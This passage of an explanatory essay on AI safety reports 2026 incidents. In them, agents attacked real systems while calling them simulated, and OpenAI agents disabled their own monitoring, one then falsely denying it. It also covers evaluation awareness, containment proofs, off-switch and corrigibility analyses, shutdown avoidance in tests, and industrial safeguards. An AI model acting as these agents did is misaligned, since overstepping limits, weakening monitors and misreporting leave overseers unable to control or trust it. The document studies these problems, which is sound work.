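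Anthropic and AISI then investigated Mythos 5 separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other companies.

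### Four accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had already found incidents in its own tests. It had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. It reported four such incidents in all, involving four models and seven runs.

These incidents did more damage than the AISI test. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

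In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind about Mythos 5. It showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

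Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious. Only about 2% of the records showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and a model without access can't attack anyone outside. The search is therefore weaker evidence that such behaviour is very rare than the total number of records makes it seem.

### Weakened monitoring

The cases that OpenAI described on 20 October involved a different kind of limit, the company's own safety monitoring. Two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News (2026), *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this might be "benign", meaning that the agents were too persistent in carrying out their instructions, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

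Either reading is possible. If someone asks an agent to remove whatever is slowing down a job, and a monitoring program is slowing it down, an agent following the request literally might remove the monitor without aiming to escape notice. The false denial is harder to explain that way. Whatever the cause, people are less likely to see what an agent does after it weakens the program that monitors it.

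### How much the incidents prove

The behavior found in these investigations is far from that of a system seizing every machine online. Investigators found no agent that was trying to take over the world or to keep itself running after its task was over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test.

Most of the well-documented cases also came from tests in which people had asked the agents to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards, so it is not very surprising that an agent sometimes attacked the wrong target. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

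That defence doesn't work for the Hugging Face agents, which wrote that they were exceeding their task and carried on. It doesn't work well for Mythos 5 either. An agent can also do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. If it will break into an outside company to pass an exercise, it might also break into a controller to keep a factory on schedule, provided it meets the other conditions for controlling the device.

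The cases also differ more than the headlines suggest. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their models to the internet and AISI did so deliberately. (Meta's model exploited a flaw at another company.) He thought the common failure was that nobody was watching the tests.

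Chan and colleagues are more worried about future, more capable systems, which they suggest could keep operating outside their owners' computers, in networks that people would struggle to contain. No agent is known to have done this in 2026. But hundreds of the Hugging Face agents divided up the work and shared what they found without any person organising them, an ability that such a network would need.

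### Whether newer models behave better

Some newer models have done better in tests. Anthropic based a simulated exercise on its own incidents and gave it no permitted solution. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models also attacked less often in AISI's replays.

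OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although it is newer and more capable than either. So newer models don't always keep to their authority better. That fits AISI's earlier finding about cheating and suggests that developers can influence this disposition but don't do so reliably.

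Even the improvement in Claude is hard to interpret, because the newer models' output also refers more often to being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model can appear safer in tests just because it is better at recognising them. Suppose two models both attack in 40% of the situations they take to be real and in 5% of those they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so it attacks in 33% of all tests. The newer one recognises 90%, so it attacks in 8.5%. The tester sees nearly a fourfold improvement, even though the two models are equally dangerous outside the laboratory.

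Some evidence suggests that training also helped. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models, and that adding more exercises in good behaviour to a model's training reduced it further. The company couldn't identify a single cause for what had gone wrong with Mythos 5.

A model that thinks a scenario is fake may instead behave worse, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved well in a real network, in which case the 30% figure is too pessimistic.

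The same problem affects reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The company was simulated, so they also studied how well the models could tell a test from real use.

Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, so asking a model whether its situation is real can produce a wrong answer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it knows the situation is not real.

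It isn't clear how much evidence would make such a model stop. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that it was on the real internet grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In AISI's replays, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise didn't lower the rate of attack.

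## What has been proved about containing and switching off an AI system

Tests of an AI system are hard to interpret if the system can recognise them. A proof about its code would avoid that problem, because it would cover every situation, real or simulated. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can answer every question about what other programs will do. The theorem behind the 2021 press release applies that limit to the question of whether a program will cause harm.

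### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten halts, while one that prints "hello" and then goes back to the start never does. It is much harder to tell whether a program will halt if it searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stops only if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 1630s that there are none, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Until then, nobody could be sure whether this short program would halt. Running it wouldn't have settled the matter, because a program that has run for a century might still stop the next day.

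To solve the halting problem, someone would need a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will halt. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such procedure. Suppose there were one, called Halt. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which works like this:

1. Contrary receives the text of a program.
2. It uses Halt to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
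3. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

If Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever when Halt outputs yes and stops when Halt outputs no, so Halt is wrong either way. Halt therefore can't be right about every program, however fast the computer or skilled the programmer.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives the same result from ordinary arithmetic instead of from a program like Contrary, which may seem to have little to do with ordinary programs. It uses the fact that no procedure can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

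### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which first runs any chosen program in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if the chosen program halts. It will hurt someone if it contains the program that counts to ten, but not if it contains the one that prints "hello" forever. Anyone could therefore find out whether a program halts by putting it inside HaltHarm and running Harm on the result, without running anything dangerous. If the program inside searched for a solution to Fermat's equation and halted when it found one, Harm's answer would have settled a 350-year-old problem. Harm would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible,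 so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. No control program can do both in every case. Preventing harm alone is easy, because a control program can stop the machine every time.

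The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already published a more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. Rice proved that if some programs have a particular property in what they do and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which anyone can count.

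*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice. The proof doesn't depend on anything special about harm or intelligence. It would work just as well if the last step of HaltHarm played a tune, and it applies equally to calendar software. It also doesn't show how likely a program is to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. For example, people reasonably open phone apps even though nobody can prove that doing so won't start a nuclear war.

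IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, told the public in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that calculations showed it would be impossible to control a superintelligent AI. The theorem is much narrower, showing only that no single test can work perfectly for all programs.

### What developers can still do

Developers can still prove things about particular programs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

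An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper shows that particular cases can be solved even when no general procedure exists. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Its members used different methods for different machines, so they didn't need one procedure that worked for all of them.

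A developer can also run only programs that have been proved safe. Suppose a company has 900 harmless programs and 100 harmful ones, and its checker can prove that 600 of the harmless ones are safe. If the company runs only those 600, it loses the use of 300 harmless programs but runs no harmful ones. Better methods of proof could reduce that loss. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that would reduce it to zero for every possible collection of programs.

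Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted that way. CSER answers that an AI could surpass people at everything they routinely do without being able to run arbitrary programs. That may be true, but companies are building agents with a command line because it lets the agents run almost any program they write. Without that ability, the agents would be less useful.

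In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest building systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it can't run forever. Testing it on every possible input of a given length is possible in principle but impractical, because even a 40-character message, at 8 bits per character, has about 2 × 10^96 possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

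They therefore propose a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. An agent runs the network in a loop that may never end, so they would also force the loop to stop after a fixed number of steps. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is too optimistic, because a system that always halts isn't necessarily safe, as the paper acknowledges. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm caused by a combination of outputs. For instance, closing either of two valves might be safe, but closing both might burst a pipe.

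Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a proof about one fixed system may no longer hold once the system modifies itself. This is a real difficulty for recursive self-improvement, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always tell whether the next change will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a supervising AI can't solve this problem, because a supervisor able to check a general system would have to be just as general and then need its own supervisor.

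That last argument is less convincing if the system has to supply a proof with every change. Checking a proof doesn't take extraordinary ability, even though finding it may. A small program checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. A developer could reject any change that came without a valid proof of safety, an approach called proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts such methods but considers them sacrifices, because a system would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe.

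A more serious practical problem is that a proof of safety requires an exact definition of harm. An engineer may be able to prove that a controller never sends more than 12 volts to a motor. To prove that the controller never harms anyone, the engineer would need a mathematical description of people and everything the motor could do to them. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that perfect safety rules exist, but nobody knows how to write such rules.

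Physical limits avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to predict what a program will do. A fuse cuts off the current at the same level whether the program is harmless or malicious. Complete isolation doesn't depend on prediction either, but Alfonseca and colleagues note that it would mean giving up most of the benefits of a superintelligence. If people can still talk to the system, it may persuade them to let it out.

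None of this, including the flaws in one argument that control is impossible, proves that people could control a superintelligence. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody has formally established that they could, and argues that they could not fully control one.

### The off-switch game

Control would be easier if the machine had a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when a machine would have such a reason. In their model, a robot's only goal is to do what is good for a certain person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

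Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and only she knows which. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she approves the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The robot does best by waiting and letting her switch it off, because she knows the action's value and it doesn't.

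This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and mistakes by the person can remove it:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

(The last column assumes that she makes mistakes equally often about good and bad actions.)

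A robot that is already certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, and it loses something if the person might make a mistake. People would sometimes want it not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot's choice depends on how confident it is, even if it is wrong. If it is wrongly certain that its target is simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 often seemed to be, the incentive to wait gives no protection.

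Making the robot less certain helps only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches how much it actually doesn't know. A robot that is much too uncertain can't tell which action is worth proposing, and the problem gets worse with more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that asking has no downside. In the first example, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot would act without asking if the delay lowered the value of waiting by more than 4. Software that has to balance a power grid within a second might often be in that position. The robot might also have another way to learn what the person wants, in which case it could disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

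People and machines may also have different pieces of information, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

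| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she can base it only on the version. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2, which gives an overall payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So an AI sometimes has a reason to bypass her even if it shares her aims completely and knows that she never reasons badly.

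If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, she could make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the AI wait for her decision less often.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that an AI that already knows everything relevant that a person knows never needs to wait for her decision about whether to switch it off. This is troubling for a system that knows more than all of humanity, because if its knowledge included what people want, asking them would give it no new information, and the game would give it no reason to let them stop it. A system that knew a great deal of science but little about people's wishes would still have a reason to ask.

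*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people reason imperfectly, uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty may not be enough, however. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that an AI should also give shutdown commands strict priority over all its other tasks, rather than weigh them against anything else.

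### The corrigibility problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a system as corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They study a simple version of the problem, in which the system has a shutdown button. It should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to stop people from pressing it;
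3. not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it;
4. build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise do its normal job.

An obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose its normal job is worth 10 points, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and blocking the button costs 1 point. The result depends on the size of the reward:

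| Reward for shutting down | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of blocking it | Value of pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the system blocks the shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the system presses the button itself or does something alarming so that people will press it. If the reward is exactly 10, the system has no reason to do either. A method called utility indifference keeps the values of shutting down and continuing equal as circumstances change.

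But the system then won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds also obey shutdown commands. It might write software for a fleet of bulldozers and leave out the shutdown code to save a second.

The system can also have a reason to press its own shutdown button. The method makes it choose as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the system could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads. Because the system chooses as though the button will stay unpressed, it values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. The same reasoning could lead it to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it loses.

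Uncertainty about its goals doesn't necessarily make a system corrigible either. Soares and colleagues imagine one that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is still learning what provides it. Such a system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be unsure how to achieve its mistaken goal but would have no doubt about the goal itself. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is trying to serve the person's real interests, but giving a robot that aim is the hard part in practice.

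The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will reliably try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this doesn't show that such an agent would ignore a request to stop before a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers to eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to. A request can likewise change what an agent believes and prefers, for instance by warning it of a danger.

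Some experiments fit this. Thorstad describes tests in which three earlier models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, and a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour. But requests make a difference only if the agent cares about them or about the danger they warn of. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out an agent that cares, but that doesn't guarantee that developers can train an agent to care reliably.

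Thorstad also criticises a solution proposed by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple game, their agents learned to collect coins efficiently without favouring either length. But if a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages only about 50. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

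*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and argues that the AI wouldn't have to manipulate people to achieve that goal.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every setting where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, and where the reward fails to penalise some disasters. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding drastic changes and doing its task. The objectives are weighted far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-priority one. For example, if disobeying loses the agent 1,000 points and the task can add at most 10, the agent never gains by disobeying.

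Under Nayebi's assumptions, an agent that has learned these objectives only approximately will rarely break the safety rules, and the upper limit on how often it does so falls as its errors get smaller. This improves substantially on the proposals from 2015, but developers would still have to make sure that the errors stay small in situations unlike those in training. If an attacker modifies the agent, the halting problem applies again, because no procedure can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever disobey. However, Nayebi shows that it is possible to check efficiently whether an agent will disobey within a limited number of steps.

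Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. The outcome depends partly on the person with the switch, who has to notice when the agent is about to do more harm than good and turn it off in time.

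## What keeps connected devices under human control

The off-switch proofs depend on a system's goals and knowledge, but a missing cable or a stiff spring works the same way whatever those goals are. Each safeguard below removes one of the five conditions that software needs to control a device.

| Safeguard | Condition it removes | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | A path to the device | Somebody adds a remote link for maintenance |
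| Separate networks with a one-way link | A path for commands | Staff open an exception and forget to close it |
| Narrow logins that expire | Authority | People renew them automatically or make them permanent |
| Hardware limits and independent safety circuits | The physical ability to cause a particular harm | Parts seize up, or staff bypass a circuit that keeps stopping the plant |
| Manual operation | Keeping control | New equipment comes without handles |
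| Staff who can run the plant | Keeping control | People retire or stop practising |

The remaining condition, knowing which commands a device accepts, is hard to remove because so many manuals are public. But owners can protect information about their own systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which stay useful to attackers for years.

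### Paths and logins

Disconnecting a machine also has drawbacks. The manufacturer can't repair it remotely, and an AI system can't use its readings to predict when a bearing will fail.

A one-way link keeps much of the benefit of connecting an AI system to a plant. In the physical version, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant's end and a receiver at the office end, with nothing that could carry a signal back. The AI system can receive every reading but can't send a command. CISA recommends this general design, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system gets no persistent access. If the system predicts that a bearing is about to fail, a person reads the message and replaces the bearing. That works for maintenance, where a day's delay rarely matters, but not for balancing a power grid within a second.

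The separation between industrial devices and the internet tends to weaken over time. A supplier might ask for a remote link to fix a fault, and the link might still be there years later. New equipment can also weaken the separation, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product works without one and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

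If an AI system does need to send commands, its owner can limit which ones it may send and when. Suppose an agent adjusts a pump for two hours a month. A thief could use a stolen permanent login at any time, but a login that works only during those two hours, if stolen at a random moment, has about a 0.3% chance of working immediately. The owner can also restrict the login to setting the pump's speed between 40% and 80%. CISA adds that logs should record the AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from an employee's. In the Ukrainian attack, the intruders' commands looked the same as an operator's.

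### A pump that can't burst its pipe

Suppose a water pump can produce 16 bar at full speed with its outlet closed, but its pipe is safe only up to 10 bar. (One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure. The figures are invented but realistic.) Software normally keeps the pressure at 6 bar.

A mechanical relief valve can limit water pressure even if software runs the pump at full speed and falsifies every reading on the operator's screen. In a valve set to 8 bar, a spring holds a disc over an opening of 5 square centimetres with a force of 400 newtons. Water at 8 bar pushes up on the disc with the same force (800,000 newtons per square metre × 0.0005 square metres). Above 8 bar, the water lifts the disc and flows back into the tank. The pressure stays near 8 bar if the opening is large enough for the pump's full flow. To raise the limit, somebody has to go to the valve and turn a screw.

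The valve prevents only one kind of harm. Software could still switch the pump off and leave a town without water, or slam shut a motorised valve further down the pipe. In a steel pipe, suddenly stopping water flowing at one metre per second raises the pressure by about 10 bar almost at once. This would bring the total to 16 bar, possibly before the spring had time to respond. An engineer who foresees this danger can prevent it by gearing the motor so low that the valve takes a minute to close. With hardware limits, people don't have to outthink a system during an attack, but an intelligent system might still find a danger that the engineers had missed.

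Springs can't deal with every hazard. If a pump might run dry, engineers can add a safety circuit with its own sensor that cuts the power. Such circuits can fail to act when they should, or stop the pump for no reason. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations:

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Stops the pump needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
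| Two sensors, either can stop the pump | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three sensors do much better than one on both measures, but they cost more to buy and maintain. The figures also apply only if the sensors fail independently. If all three report through the plant's ordinary network, an attacker who controls the network can block all their signals at once. A safety circuit therefore needs its own wiring and must not be connected to the software it guards against.

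Neglect weakens these devices too, because nobody notices a stuck relief valve while the software is working properly. If 2% of valves seize up each year and the owner tests and repairs them annually, a valve will be stuck about 1% of the time on average. If the owner does this only every ten years, that rises to about 9%.

### People who can take over

Many pumps have a switch with three positions: hand, off and automatic. In the hand position, the pump runs without any command from the software. The switch is useful only if somebody can reach it and knows how to run the pump safely.

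CISA recommends that owners be able to return a process to ordinary automation or manual operation, and that they decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they do so. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. To prevent this, owners can train staff to check the AI system's output against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or their own senses. A technician who hears a pump straining can suspect a fault even when the screens display normal readings, as they did at Natanz. But this training takes working time, and a plant that never has an emergency may not benefit from it.

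Requiring a person to approve commands is less reliable when most alarms are false. If a monitoring program flags 99% of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones, and one command in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million commands it will flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. An operator who approves every flagged command without looking will be right about 99% of the time, and so will come to see checking as a waste of effort. CISA lists false alarms as a risk because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

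A plant can reduce the number of human approvals by using hardware to block dangerous commands and asking people only about rare, important decisions. It still has to determine which decisions the AI system may make. CISA and its partners judge that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

### What the law requires

The agencies' guidance is voluntary. The binding rules mostly apply to manufacturers and developers.

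In Britain, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have covered consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not give every device the same default password, the weakness that Mirai exploited. They must also tell people how to report a flaw and state how long they will provide security updates. But the rules set no minimum period for updates, and they don't cover the controllers in a waterworks.

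The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers far more, including much industrial equipment. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, they will also have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings and usually deal with new flaws for at least five years.

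Products sold before that date are exempt from the main requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the twenty-year-old controllers that are hardest to protect will legally stay in use. Even a new controller could stay in use for fifteen years after its five years of support end.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used in supplying water, gas and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse their output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), and halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. A stop button doesn't ensure that anyone can keep the water, gas or electricity supply running once the AI system is off.

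The Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

### Limits on the AI systems themselves

A relief valve can't stop a million hijacked cameras from flooding a website with traffic. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such fears have led companies and governments to propose limits on AI systems as well as on devices. None of the proposals below was legally binding as of December 2026.

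*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code for model behavior that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if training had made the agents follow them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

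OpenAI and Anthropic want to control how quickly AI systems improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

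Amodei's September plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, as some supervisors do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

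### The dispute over the yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin. A limit on training compute would be easier to understand, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

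Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight but thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and developers could easily game it. Limiting it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable while barely changing its perplexity.

The second and third objections are hard to answer. A company trying to stay below a limit has a reason to make its model look worse, for example by excluding text similar to the test from its training data. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. Ivanov's estimate for publicly downloadable models suggests that a freeze on perplexity might only halve the pace of progress. A combination of measures would be harder to game, and Pachocki suggested using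 perplexity alongside others.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

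The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that AI might reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would total only 12 weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

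A fixed wait matters more as the loop speeds up. In the loop that completes nine doublings in 17 months, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes 16 days. If every doubling required a new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the first by about 10% and nearly double the ninth. It would also keep the time between generations from falling below 14 days. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company's older models could continue the research during the wait.

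Amodei opposes completely stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose enormous benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, delaying its cure by a year could lead to up to 100,000 more deaths. But slowing AI development by a year wouldn't necessarily delay a cure by a year, since clinical trials also take time and companies could keep using existing models for medical research.

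A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its competitors. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is a good argument for shared rules, but Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

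### Who sets the limits

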